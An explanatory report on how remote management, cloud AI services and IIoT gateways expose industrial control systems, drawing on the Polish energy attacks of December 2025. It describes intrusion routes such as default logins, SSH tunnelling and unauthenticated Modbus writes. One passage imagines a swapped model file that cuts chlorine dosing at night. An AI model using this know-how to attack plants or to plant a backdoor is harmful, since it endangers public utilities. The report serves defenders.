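# Remote Access, Cloud Services and Industrial IoT Links as Security Risks in AI-Enabled Control Systems

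## How is AI connected to industrial machinery, and where can outsiders reach it?

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes in places such as power grids, factories, railways and water works. The US standards agency NIST says in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that early systems were isolated and ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware. Cheap network and wireless parts have since replaced much of that older technology, and plant owners now use the connections for remote repairs, business reporting and, increasingly, to add artificial intelligence.

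AI in a plant may forecast when a pump will fail, recommend a setting to an operator, or adjust the machinery directly. It often runs on another company's computers. Measurements leave the site through networked sensors and gateways (the industrial internet of things, or IIoT), results may return by the same route, and equipment suppliers log in remotely to do maintenance. The physical process therefore comes to depend on parts that the plant's owner does not run. Any of these connections can break, and an attacker can abuse any of them.

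### Sensors, controllers and setpoints

Most automatic control works in a loop. A sensor measures something physical and sends the value to a controller. The controller uses its program and a setpoint (the target value, such as a temperature or a chemical dose) to work out a response, then sends a command to a valve or motor. The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that, as IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* explains, reads sensors, runs a program written by an engineer, and drives the equipment. Engineers call that program the control logic.

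In a small fictional water works, water flows at 100 litres per second and a pump adds chlorine at a dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre. The PLC reads a flow meter, multiplies the flow by the dose setpoint, and runs the pump at the result, 150 milligrams of chlorine per second (a little over half a kilogram an hour). If the flow falls to 80 litres per second, the PLC automatically cuts the pump to 120 milligrams per second. The dose setpoint does not change.

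Reactions in the water consume 0.5 mg/L of the chlorine, leaving a residual of 1.0 mg/L. An analyser measures this residual at the outlet of a well-mixed tank of 360 cubic metres. The tank holds one hour's flow, so a change in dose shows up slowly. If someone raises the setpoint from 1.5 to 2.0 mg/L and consumption stays the same, the residual rises towards 1.5 mg/L, following the curve 1.0 + 0.5 × (1 − e^−t), with t in hours. It reaches about 1.32 mg/L after one hour and about 1.48 mg/L after three.

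Operators watch all this through a supervisory system, or SCADA, which gathers readings from many controllers, displays them and raises alarms. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send them new setpoints. Loops can also nest, with the output of a slow loop becoming the setpoint of a fast one. AI fits naturally into the slow loop, where a model takes over the operator's job of deciding the dose while the PLC goes on adjusting the pump to the flow.

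Some plants also have a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors and logic and shuts equipment down when the process crosses set limits. According to NIST, these systems are used mostly in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. Designers traditionally kept them completely separate from the ordinary control system, but some modern ones exchange data with it.

### The layers of a plant

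Engineers commonly describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which runs from the machinery at level 0 up to corporate systems at level 5. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, and seven partner agencies published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology (OT) that sorts typical uses by level. Its version of the levels comes from Santander Pelaez's *Controlling network access to ICS systems* (2023).

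| Level | What sits there | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of the data that trains models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs | Small pre-trained models, for example to spot anomalies locally |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, operator screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Databases of past readings, engineering workstations | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
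| 4 and 5: business and enterprise networks | Office computers, corporate servers | Large language models and AI agents; joint analysis of plant and office data |

Predictive models dominate levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, on data that the plant has exported. Between levels 3 and 4 lies the demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network where traffic between office and plant is checked. Santander Pelaez adds that nothing below level 4 should have direct internet access. In a plant that follows this scheme, an intruder from the internet has to get through the office network and then the DMZ before reaching a controller.

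IIoT equipment does not fit the hierarchy well. Santander Pelaez lists IIoT devices and communications gateways at level 0, alongside the machinery. NIST instead describes an "edge" tier on site that connects to a "platform" tier, possibly in a cloud, over a link that may be a 4G or 5G network. The platform can forward control commands to the edge as well as collect data from it. So a gateway with its own mobile modem, installed next to a PLC, connects the bottom of the hierarchy to outside networks without passing through the DMZ.

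Owners do not always choose to build such a connection. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need the internet to function. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026) that an unsecured radio link can be part of the network's edge even when it is missing from the network diagrams.

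### Four degrees of authority

The damage a model could do depends more on its authority over the process than on the level at which it runs. That authority comes in four degrees.

The lowest is reading. A read-only system takes in measurements and produces forecasts or alerts, like the predictive-maintenance software that CISA and ASD's ACSC use as an example. If it is wrong, the plant may replace a part too early or miss a fault. (An intruder with the same access is another matter. US agencies reported in August 2026 that attackers were using read access to Siemens PLCs to prepare for later write operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*.)

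The next type of connection is advisory, meaning the model recommends a value and an operator decides whether to enter it. Australian Water Association's *Hybrid machine learning process improves operations in South Australian trial* describes one such tool, ChemDose+, which supports operators' dosing decisions under a contract covering ten water treatment plants. The operator's judgement is the safeguard, but CISA and ASD's ACSC expect heavy reliance on AI to erode manual skills and awareness of the process. An operator who accepts every recommendation is in effect letting the model choose the setpoint.

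A system with the third degree of authority writes setpoints itself. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes RLTune, a 2026 product that runs on top of a water plant's existing controls and adjusts chemical dosing, pumps and blowers. Its makers first train it on a year or two of the plant's records. Martha White, a co-founder, argues that people have no time to change a dosing rate every five minutes, though the operator can still take manual control at any time. The ability to send data or commands into the control system is called write-back. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey, 26% of operational AI deployments had write-back, while another 26% of answers were "unsure".

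The highest degree is changing the control logic. Engineers can program a PLC to refuse setpoints outside a safe range, but that limit is part of the logic, so anyone who can rewrite the logic can remove it. Where AI actively updates control logic, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise building in points at which a person must step in, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies also expect vendors to sell more devices whose AI can modify control. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

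In practice, the ability to control machinery depends more on the permissions of the connection and account than on the software using them. A forecasting tool may only need to read data but still log in with an account that can write to the control system, perhaps because the installer found that easier. Anyone who steals that account could then move a valve, even though the tool itself never does.

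### One dosing cycle at the water works

In an AI-enabled version of the water works, a model hosted in a provider's cloud calculates the chlorine dose. An edge gateway, an on-site device that collects data from the PLC and translates it for outside systems, sends readings out and brings setpoints back over a mobile link. A vendor's technicians maintain the equipment from their own offices. They log in to the gateway's administration page and to an engineering workstation on the plant network, from which they can reprogram the PLC and reconfigure the supervisory system. The plant's own operators can override the dose from their SCADA screens.

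Real plants have much the same parts. *Development and deployment of data driven optimization models* describes a cloud-based system from the engineering firm Jacobs that produces dosing strategies and has been deployed at eight full-scale treatment plants. *A cloud-based infrastructure to deploy supervisory forecast models* describes a cloud forecast added to an existing controller for coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together.

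A cycle starts when the flow meter and the chlorine analyser send readings of 100 litres per second and 1.0 mg/L to the PLC by cable. An outsider would have to enter the site to touch those cables, but wireless sensors would be easier to reach. The gateway reads both values from the PLC and sends them out over the mobile link. This link is the first exposure point, an interface through which someone outside the control network can read from the network, write to it or change its settings. The mobile operator runs the link, and if the gateway's SIM card gives it a public internet address, anyone on the internet can also try to connect to the gateway.

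The readings arrive at a cloud interface, where anyone who holds the gateway's credentials can send true or false numbers. The model calculates a setpoint of 1.5 mg/L from the recent readings, and a second cloud interface sends it to the gateway. Someone who controls the provider's account could send a different setpoint. The gateway writes the setpoint into the PLC's memory, the PLC multiplies it by the flow, and the pump delivers 150 milligrams per second. SCADA shows the value at its next poll. The residual responds over the following hours, and the analyser's readings feed later cycles.

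Three more interfaces lie outside the cycle. The provider's staff retrain or replace the model through a cloud console, and the vendor has one login to the gateway's administration page and another to the engineering workstation.

### Data, command and management paths

These interfaces fall along three paths. The data path carries measurements to the model, and the command path carries the model's output to the pump. The management path covers every route through which someone can reconfigure the model, the gateway, the PLC or the supervisory system.

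| Exposure point | Path | Who could reach it from outside | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway's mobile link | Data and command | The mobile operator; strangers, if the address is public | Readings on their way out, setpoints on their way in |
| Cloud interface that accepts readings | Data | Holders of the gateway's credentials | The model's picture of the plant |
| Cloud interface that issues setpoints | Command | The provider's staff, or a thief of their accounts | The dose |
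| Cloud console | Management | The provider's staff, or a thief of their accounts | The model and its settings |
| Gateway's administration page | Management | The vendor; strangers, if the page faces the internet | Everything the gateway reads or writes |
| Login to the engineering workstation | Management | The vendor, or a thief of its accounts | The control logic, the alarms and the operators' screens |

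The difference is clearest when each path causes the same harm, such as water with 2.0 mg/L of chlorine instead of 1.5.

On the data path, this happens if the model receives a falsely low residual, say 0.5 instead of 1.0, and raises the dose to compensate. The model functions as designed whether an attacker altered the number or the analyser drifted. If the false value enters between the gateway and the cloud, the SCADA screens still show the true residual, and an attentive operator could notice the mismatch. If the analyser is at fault, the screens are wrong as well.

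Anyone who controls the link or the provider's account can send a setpoint of 2.0 to the PLC without tampering with the AI model, and the pump will follow it. Operators can still see the number on their screens, because SCADA reads the setpoint from the PLC.

Someone with access to the management path can leave the setpoint at 1.5 and change the calculation in the PLC, so that the pump delivers 200 milligrams per second while the screens still show the old dose. The change shows up only in the residual, and only after a delay caused by the tank. The same person can also change the alarm limits that should flag it, from the same workstation. This doesn't require an attacker either, since a technician who loads the wrong version of the program can produce the same result.

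The paths share equipment. At the water works, readings and setpoints pass through one gateway, so anyone who controls its administration page also controls the data and command paths. Cloud services add more shared components. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues), a review of research from 2012 to 2026 on control systems that run partly in the cloud, notes that the plant owner must now trust cloud providers, software suppliers and the stores that hold the models. It lists compromised credentials, unsafe model updates and misconfiguration among the failures that can alter physical behaviour.

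### Why some exposure points matter more than others

The likely harm from any one interface at the water works depends on who can reach it, how the system checks their identity, and what authority they have once inside. Without these details, the number of exposure points and the maximum output of the chlorine pump would be of little help.

How easily outsiders can reach a device depends partly on when it is accessible and which way its connections run. In earlier guidance on how to document OT systems, NCSC (2025) asks whether a device is accessible around the clock or only on demand, whether it accepts incoming connections, how close it is to the internet, and whether someone could physically plug into it. A vendor login that operators switch on for two hours a year gives an intruder far less opportunity than a page that is always open.

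What outsiders can do with this access depends on authentication. IBM notes that many OT systems lack multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity beyond the password) and reuse weak or default passwords, which lets an attacker log in as a legitimate engineer. At the PLC, the attacker's session looks like ordinary maintenance.

The authority of a device or connection limits the damage an intruder can do through it. NCSC separates an asset's exposure from its criticality, and the two often differ. A safety controller is vital but has few connections, while a firewall at the network's edge matters less to daily operation but is constantly exposed to outside networks. The worst combination at the water works would be a gateway administration page that is open to the internet, has a default password, and belongs to a device that can write to the PLC. The engineering workstation has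 more authority because it can reach the control logic, but with named accounts, a second login factor and access only on request, far fewer people could misuse it. NCSC advises owners to document the systems with the greatest impact first, then the third-party connections that can change a component's configuration or control the process directly. At the water works, those connections are the command and management paths.

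Owners may not know which connections exist or what they permit. In their August 2026 advisory, the US agencies cautioned that owners who rely on service providers or integrators with remote access may not realise that their PLCs are exposed. Help Net Security also reports that an AI deployment typically involves an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and that none of them documents whether the combined system can send commands to the controls. The owner of the water works could have a correct manual from each company and still have to test whether a value from the cloud can control the pump.

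## How does remote management let an intruder into a plant?

At the water works, the vendor's technicians can reprogram the PLC from their office. Plants allow this because controllers and gateways need updates and repairs, the people who understand a machine often work for its manufacturer, and some sites have no staff. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, a Polish national response team's account of attacks in December 2025, describes the substations that connect wind and solar farms to the grid as typically unmanned and remotely managed.

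An intruder who obtains a management login often does not need to get past any other defenses. Technicians must be able to load a new program, change a password or restart a device, and those functions are enough for sabotage.

### VPN and firewall appliances

A VPN (virtual private network) is an encrypted tunnel across the internet that lets a laptop in the vendor's office work as if it were plugged into the plant's network. The device at the plant's end of the tunnel is often also the firewall, which controls what traffic may pass between parts of the network. Ordinary users can reach only what the firewall's rules allow, but an administrator can change the rules, add accounts and turn off logging.

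Intruders broke into a large Polish plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska found that they entered through the VPN portal, using accounts with no second login factor. Passwords stored in some accounts logged them in to the next computer automatically. The intruders then added a firewall rule allowing any traffic to one device, disabled logging for it, and gave it a name that imitated one already in the configuration.

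If the owner of the water works used a firewall to separate the gateway's network from the engineering workstation, it would not stop someone who administers the firewall.

### Remote screens

Remote Desktop, which comes with Windows, and VNC (virtual network computing), which runs on many kinds of equipment, show one computer's screen on another and send mouse clicks and keystrokes back. An intruder who reaches an operator's screen this way gets the operator's controls, with the pumps and setpoints already labelled. At the water works, the intruder could type 2.0 into the dose field.

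Groups with little technical skill have repeatedly broken into plants through remote access. CISA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an advisory that US agencies issued with foreign partners on 9 December, covers intrusions in the water, food and energy sectors. The groups scan the internet for VNC connections to operator screens and get in where the password is weak, missing or still the factory default. They have then changed setpoints and passwords, tried to alter the equipment's upper and lower limits, and cleared alarms, including ones already active when they got in.

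Victims most often reported a temporary loss of view, in which operators could no longer watch or adjust the process from their screens and staff had to run it by hand. Some attacks caused physical damage, but none had injured anyone by the time of the advisory. Even a minor intrusion can be expensive if the owner has to hire a programmer to restore the PLC.

The agencies think these groups often misunderstand the processes they interfere with and cannot predict what their changes will do. The groups also exaggerate their successes on social media and frequently misidentify their victims, so their posts are poor evidence of what happened, and the victims' reports are better.

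CISA recommends limiting remote accounts to "view-only" where possible. An intruder with the password could then watch the process but would need to exploit another flaw to change it. Owners who find an exposed system with a weak or default password should assume that someone has already broken in.

### Web consoles and vendor support tools

Gateways and similar devices usually have an administration page that opens in a browser. Anyone who logs in can typically change the device's password, network address and firmware (the built-in software that runs it). On an edge gateway, the administrator also chooses which PLC values the device reads and writes. At the water works, that choice determines whether the cloud can only read the residual or can also set the dose.

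A strong password does not help if the login check is faulty. CISA's *Siemens Industrial Edge Devices*, a 2025 advisory, covers a flaw that let an attacker without credentials pose as a legitimate user of on-site computers that run applications close to the machinery. In January 2026 Siemens disclosed another flaw, with the maximum severity score of 10.0, in the software kit for building such devices. The company planned no fix for many older version lines, so their owners would have to upgrade to a newer one. In a plant that runs around the clock, the upgrade may have to wait for a planned shutdown.

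Vendors and large operators also use support tools that put many devices, sometimes at many sites, behind one login. An administrator can open sessions on the devices or give other people access. These tools have flaws too. AhnLab's *Siemens Product Security Update Advisory* lists 2026 vulnerabilities in several products, including a network management program and RUGGEDCOM CROSSBOW, which controls who may log in to field equipment. The flaws across these products include login bypasses and unauthorised password resets. A plant that buys an access manager to make remote maintenance safer therefore has to patch it as urgently as the devices behind it.

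CISA advises owners to scan their own internet addresses for exposed VNC so they can find connections that vendors and other third parties have set up. NCSC recommends that vendors connect through an intermediary and that owners open access only when someone needs it.

### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. Every site had a FortiGate appliance, a combined VPN and firewall, whose login was exposed to the internet and required no second factor. CERT Polska could not recover complete logs because the attackers had reset the appliances to factory settings. Some appliances had been vulnerable to known flaws, in certain cases for long periods. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so a single stolen login could have opened many of them.

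Many sites had divided their networks into segments, but the attackers had administrator rights on the appliance that enforced the division. Behind it they found equipment that still had its default logins.

| Equipment | Its job | Way in | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi remote terminal units | Report to the grid operator's control room and carry out its commands | Web console, default account | Loaded corrupted firmware, so that the unit restarted endlessly |
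| Mikronika remote terminal units | Same | Default login with full system rights | Deleted the system's files |
| Hitachi protection relays (two cases) | Detect and isolate electrical faults | Default account on a file-transfer service | Deleted essential files, so that the relay shut down and would not restart |
| Operators' computers (some sites) | Display the state of the substation | Remote Desktop, default administrator password | Ran a program that destroys data |
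| Moxa serial device servers | Connect serial equipment to the network | Web console, default login | Reset the device, changed its password and gave it an unreachable address |

Simple precautions would have stopped some of this. Where an operator's computer had a different administrator password, the attackers failed to guess it and the computer survived. Newer Hitachi firmware could check that an update carried a valid digital signature, but no one had switched the check on at any site that had it. (A flaw that Hitachi fixed only in a later version would have let attackers bypass the check anyway.)

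The damage to the remote terminal units cut the farms off from the distribution operators, who could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

The plant systems that the attackers damaged had no AI components. (CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of a file-destroying script that the attackers ran against a manufacturing company the same day.) The case still applies to AI-enabled plants, because a cloud model's readings and setpoints travel through the same sort of equipment. If the gateway at the water works had a default login, an intruder could reset it, as the attackers did with the Moxa devices, and cut the model off from the plant. The intruder could also leave the gateway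 running and change the values it carries, which operators would probably take longer to notice.

### The controller beneath the server

An AI model runs on a server that has its own management interfaces. The water works' cloud provider has to protect these interfaces, but a plant that runs a model on its own hardware has to protect them itself.

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board. Administrators use it to repair the server when the operating system has crashed or the machine is switched off. According to *Lights Out* (HD Moore, 2026), one login to this controller gives access to the server's keyboard, screen and mouse, its power switch, the media it starts up from, and its firmware. An intruder with this access could replace the AI model or the program that sends out its setpoints.

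An intruder in the controller is difficult to remove because the controller has its own memory and storage, which reinstalling the server's operating system does not affect. Eclypsium, a company that studies firmware security, notes that antivirus software on the server runs at the wrong level to detect the intrusion. The attackers at the Polish heat plant used a comparable route when they started a server from their own disk image through its remote keyboard-and-screen interface and overwrote parts of its disks.

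Moore's scan found 83,659 of these controllers on the public internet, not counting suspected decoys. Many support IPMI, an older management protocol with a serious design flaw. Before any login, the controller sends a hash, a value computed from the account's password, to anyone who requests it. Attackers can test guesses against the hash on their own computers, so the controller records no failed logins.

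Moore found 24,129 machines that gave out such hashes. A separate scan by the security firm Lava found 24,650, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). Lava's researchers judged that about a third of the hashes could be cracked using public password lists or predictable factory formats. They also tested two machines at a US company that rents out servers with graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models, and recovered the factory password of both. The scans covered servers of every kind, though, and most of them probably have nothing to do with industrial AI.

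Attackers exploit these controllers. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes a login bypass in AMI's MegaRAC controller software that CISA added to its list of exploited flaws on 25 June 2025. Heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reports that researchers found two ways that same year to install manipulated firmware that would give an attacker permanent access.

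On 1 April 2026 Cisco disclosed a controller flaw with a severity score of 9.8 that let anyone who could reach the login reset the administrator's password. The affected products included the IEC6400, an edge computing appliance. Cisco knew of no malicious use at the time.

### Serving, managing and updating the model

The model-serving interface accepts readings and returns the model's answers, so someone who controls it can alter the answers without changing the model file. In August 2025 Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described a chain of flaws in a popular open-source program for serving models. The flaws could let an attacker without a login take over the server, steal its models and manipulate their responses. NVIDIA released a fix the same day.

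Many owners leave the interfaces that serve their AI models open to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 reachable hosts in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for using language models on one's own hardware. A dosing model at a waterworks would probably use different software, so the figure is better evidence of how people set up AI servers than of how many plants are exposed.

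An orchestration console lets one administrator install, configure and update applications on many edge devices, so a bad change can reach every connected site. In April 2026, Siemens' *Authorization Bypass Vulnerability in Industrial Edge Management* disclosed that an attacker without a login could use the console's remote connection feature to tunnel to a device. The attack worked only if that feature was on and the attacker had found the right port and a particular header. Any login on the device itself still protected it, which probably explains much of the difference between this flaw's severity score of 7.1 and the January flaw's 10.0.

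There is less evidence of attacks through the update channel that delivers new versions of a model. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack (2026), an individual researcher, counted about 25,000 exposed Ollama servers in April. (SentinelLABS's total is larger partly because it accumulated hosts over repeated scans.) insecurestack also tested the functions that write to such a server, but only on the researcher's own machines. The test shows what a stranger could do to an open server, but not that anyone has done it.

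In Poland, attackers sent a corrupted file to Hitachi units through the ordinary update function, and the units accepted it because their signature check was off. A plant that loads new AI models without checking where they came from has the same weakness.

### What a changed file, threshold or mapping would do

Suppose an intruder replaces the model file at the water works with one that behaves normally by day but lowers the chlorine setpoint from 1.5 to 1.0 mg/L at night. The PLC then cuts the pump from 150 to 100 milligrams per second. The chlorine residual falls from 1.0 mg/L towards 0.5, reaching about 0.68 after one hour and 0.52 after three, which leaves less chlorine to control microbes in the pipes. Operators can see the lower setpoint on their screens, but they may trust it because it comes from the usual source. If the provider tests new files only on daytime readings, it will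 miss the change.

A changed alarm threshold has no effect until something else goes wrong. Suppose an alarm sounds when the residual rises above 1.2 mg/L. If the dose jumps to 2.0, the residual passes 1.2 after about 31 minutes and the operators can step in. If someone has already raised the threshold to 1.6, the alarm never sounds, because the residual levels off at 1.5.

The sensor mapping is a table in the gateway that matches values in the PLC to the model's inputs. An error there can be harder to spot than a wrong dose. Suppose the model sets the dose to the target residual of 1.0 plus the amount it estimates the water consumes, which it calculates as the dose minus the measured residual. Someone edits the mapping so that the dose setpoint, 1.5, reaches the model labelled as the residual. The model then calculates that the water consumes nothing and lowers the dose to 1.0. In the next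 cycle the mislabelled value is also 1.0, which matches the target, so the model leaves the dose there while the real residual falls towards 0.5.

In this case, the model file and the PLC's program are unchanged, and every value the model receives does come from the PLC. An installer could cause the same fault by choosing the wrong menu item. An operator who compared the SCADA screens with the model's inputs would find the mistake.

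## How can an attack travel over industrial IoT links?

The edge gateway at the water works connects the plant's network to a mobile network, so an attack can get through it even if the vendor's technicians protect their logins well. In December 2025 attackers got through two such devices, at two unrelated sites, and stopped a steam turbine at a Polish heat plant.

### What a link consists of

An IIoT link runs from a sensor through a gateway and a carrier network to a platform that stores or analyses the data. At the water works, the carrier network is the mobile operator's. Protocols are the rules for how devices format and exchange messages. A gateway usually uses one protocol to communicate with the plant's equipment and another to communicate with outside systems.

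*Reporte de Vulnerabilidades en IIoT. Proyecto DEFENDER* (Almansa Jiménez, Fernández Maimó and Perales Gómez, 2024) describes Modbus as easy to implement and widely used between supervisory systems and PLCs. One device sends a request, such as "write this value to this address", and the other carries it out. The request has no field for a password or the sender's identity. If the PLC at the water works uses plain Modbus, any device that can reach it over the network can ask it to change the dose setpoint to 2.0 mg/L. A version with encryption and certificates has existed since 2018, but hardly anyone uses it, according to *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026).

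OPC UA is a newer industrial protocol that lets both sides prove their identity with digital certificates and encrypt what they send, but installers can switch these protections off. Even when they are on, the certificate identifies the gateway, not the person controlling it, so an intruder who has taken over the gateway can use its certificate.

MQTT is common on the outward side because it needs little bandwidth. Devices publish messages under a topic, such as "residual", to a central server called a broker, which passes them to every subscriber. The broker can require a password or certificate and limit which topics each device may publish to, but the owner has to set this up. Vakhnovskyi cites internet scans that found more than 102,000 brokers that required no authentication. A subscriber normally receives the topic and the value without proof of who published them. At the water works,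 a broker with loose permissions would let another customer's gateway publish a chlorine setpoint under the plant's topic.

None of the three protocols checks whether a reading is accurate. If the analyser drifts, OPC UA will deliver the wrong number with a valid certificate.

### Why AI adds links

A conventional dosing loop needs a flow meter, an analyser and a PLC, which can all work without an outside connection. An AI model needs data to learn from, usually of more kinds than the loop uses. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* that each additional sensor, actuator and gateway gives attackers another place to try. Many of these devices come with default passwords and receive few security updates.

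In the indoor farms that Vakhnovskyi studied, a typical growing zone has 20 to 40 sensors and 8 to 15 devices that act on the environment, and the system stores readings every ten seconds. The platform combines data from more than 30 farms and uses what it learns at one to control others.

A water works that uses a model to adjust its process through the day cannot switch off its data link without losing the model, though it can keep a vendor's login off for most of the year. When several sites send data to one model, they have that model in common, even if their owners have never dealt with each other. Utilities are also building more private mobile networks and industrial IoT systems, which Fierce Network's *Utilities embrace private networks. Attackers are embracing them too* describes as part of what attackers can now target.

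### How a gateway becomes a bridge

A gateway that works as intended copies a few chosen values from one network to the other, so someone looking at a diagram could conclude that nothing else can get through.

Most gateways and industrial routers are small general-purpose computers, and many offer SSH, an encrypted remote login for administrators. SSH can also carry other traffic inside the login session, which is called tunnelling. An administrator might use a tunnel to reach a device behind the gateway, and an intruder with the same login can do the same. The device then receives connections that appear to come from the gateway, with which it routinely communicates.

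Attacks can also travel through mobile modems. In one case described in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026), attackers installed SSH software on victims' modems to give themselves remote access.

### From a wind farm to a heat plant

The Polish plant produces electricity and heat together and supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. Around 7 a.m. on 29 December 2025, the same day as the attacks on wind and solar farms, its steam turbine shut down, along with the system that treats its process water. Contractors were doing maintenance, so the plant's staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. The staff reported the event to the national response team for information only.

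CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reconstructs an attack route that began at a wind farm. The response team suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks.

The attackers entered the wind farm through its exposed VPN and firewall appliance, as at the other sites. A second login factor would probably have blocked a login with a stolen password, but not necessarily an attack on a flaw in the appliance.

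Inside, they found a mobile router that linked the substation to the grid operator over a private APN, a closed section of a mobile operator's network that only one customer's SIM cards can join. Polish grid operators had tried to protect this connection by requiring wind farm equipment to communicate with them over a serial line, a simple cable connection that does not carry ordinary network traffic. CERT Polska explained in its first report that this makes it harder to attack the grid operator from a compromised substation.

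The wind farm followed the rule, but the rule did not cover the router's administration interface. A second cable, an Ethernet connection, linked the router to a part of the wind farm's network that the compromised firewall managed. The attackers used this connection to log in to the router by SSH several times during December. The installer had changed the default password, and investigators could not establish whether the attackers had obtained the new one or used a flaw in the router. If the installer had left out that cable or turned off administration over it, the attackers would have had no network path to the login.

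The attackers most likely used an SSH tunnel to get from the router into the private APN, and from 18 December they scanned it repeatedly for other devices. The network allowed any connected device to contact any other. Client isolation, which blocks connections between devices on the same network, would have confined the attackers to the wind farm's router and any central systems the router needed to reach.

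One device the attackers found was a WAGO controller with a built-in mobile modem, which the heat plant used to communicate with the grid operator. Its administration page was open to the private APN, and the "admin" account still had the default password. SSH was off by default on the mobile side, but the attackers probably turned it on through the page. Changing the password or closing the page to the mobile side would have blocked this step, unless the attackers had found another flaw.

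The WAGO controller was also connected to the plant's own network, where it could reach the supervisory system and the equipment that ran the process. The plant had a firewall at the main entry point to its network. The attackers tried to log in to it under several account names and failed, then failed again three days later, but the mobile connection had already let them into the network behind it. A firewall between the WAGO controller and the rest of the plant, allowing only the few connections that the grid operator's data required, could have stopped them at the controller.

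The attackers spent a week exploring. They scanned the network on Sunday 21 December, tried remote desktop services the next day, apparently without success, and connected to three Siemens PLCs on Christmas Day. In *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*, Netresec, a company that teaches industrial network forensics, argues that an alarm on this activity would have given the plant time to act. Traffic in a plant follows regular patterns, so a controller that suddenly contacts every address on the network should stand out. Netresec has a commercial interest in this argument, but the dates support it, since eleven days passed between the first scans of the private APN and the shutdown.

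On 29 December the attackers returned at about 5:30 a.m. According to the plant's staff, they put the Siemens controllers (PLCs) into STOP mode, which halts their programs, and set passwords that kept operators from restarting them or changing the control logic. The attackers didn't need a software flaw to do this, since stopping a PLC is an ordinary maintenance command. If the owner had already set passwords, they would probably have hindered the attackers.

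The attackers also reset seven serial device servers and three network switches and gave them unreachable addresses, as they had done at the wind and solar farms. They tried to reach some of the plant's motor drives too, but used the wrong port. The operators started recovering at about 7:30, while the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. The plant was soon running again, and its customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

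### Three months and a few surviving logs

The investigation took more than three months. Marcin Dudek, head of CERT Polska, told the DEF CON security conference that "what first looked like human error turned into a three-month hunt" (Help Net Security, *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant*, 2026). Investigators first suspected that someone had left the WAGO controller open to the internet, but ruled that out after checking records of such devices at Polish internet addresses. They then learned about the controller's SIM card and worked backwards from it to the wind farm.

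Much of the evidence had gone, and the attackers had not destroyed all of it themselves.

| Source of evidence | What happened to it | What investigators could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| WAGO controller at the heat plant | Attackers corrupted its storage | Nothing, even after laboratory work |
| Siemens PLCs | Operators reset them and reloaded backups to restart the plant | Nothing; Siemens confirmed that the logs were gone |
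| Wind farm's VPN and firewall | Attackers reset it | Its logs were lost |
| Wind farm's mobile router | Attackers reset it, but its event database survived | Dates of the SSH logins |
| Mobile operator's records | Survived | Connections inside the private APN |
| Heat plant's network traffic logs | Survived | Scans, failed logins and connections to the PLCs |

The router's logs survived the factory reset because the router ran an older version of its software, which kept the event database. Newer versions erase it, so on an up-to-date router the reset would probably have removed the SSH logins, and investigators would have had to depend on the mobile operator for this part of the route.

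Timings in separate logs support the movement from the private APN into the plant. Tunnelling is the most likely explanation, but investigators did not observe it directly, and they don't know how the attackers got into the mobile router. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the wider campaign was attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, but CERT Polska did not name a culprit for the attack on this plant.

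### A private network is not a trusted one

A private APN hides devices from strangers scanning the internet, because the devices need no public internet address. Security Affairs' *CISA Warns Water Utilities* reports that many of the US water-utility controllers that attackers hit in July 2026 were connected to mobile modems with no firewall or gateway between them and the internet. A private APN would have hidden them from such scans.

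A device inside the network is not necessarily safe. The mobile network checks that a SIM card belongs to the customer, but not who controls the device that holds it. The grid operator's private APN connected sites whose owners had different security standards, so the heat plant depended on the firewall of a wind farm with which it had no other connection.

On 30 July 2026, nine days before the Polish findings came out, FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) listed a private APN as one way to isolate mobile modems. That is still reasonable advice for a controller on the open internet, but a water utility that took only this step could end up with the arrangement that failed in Poland.

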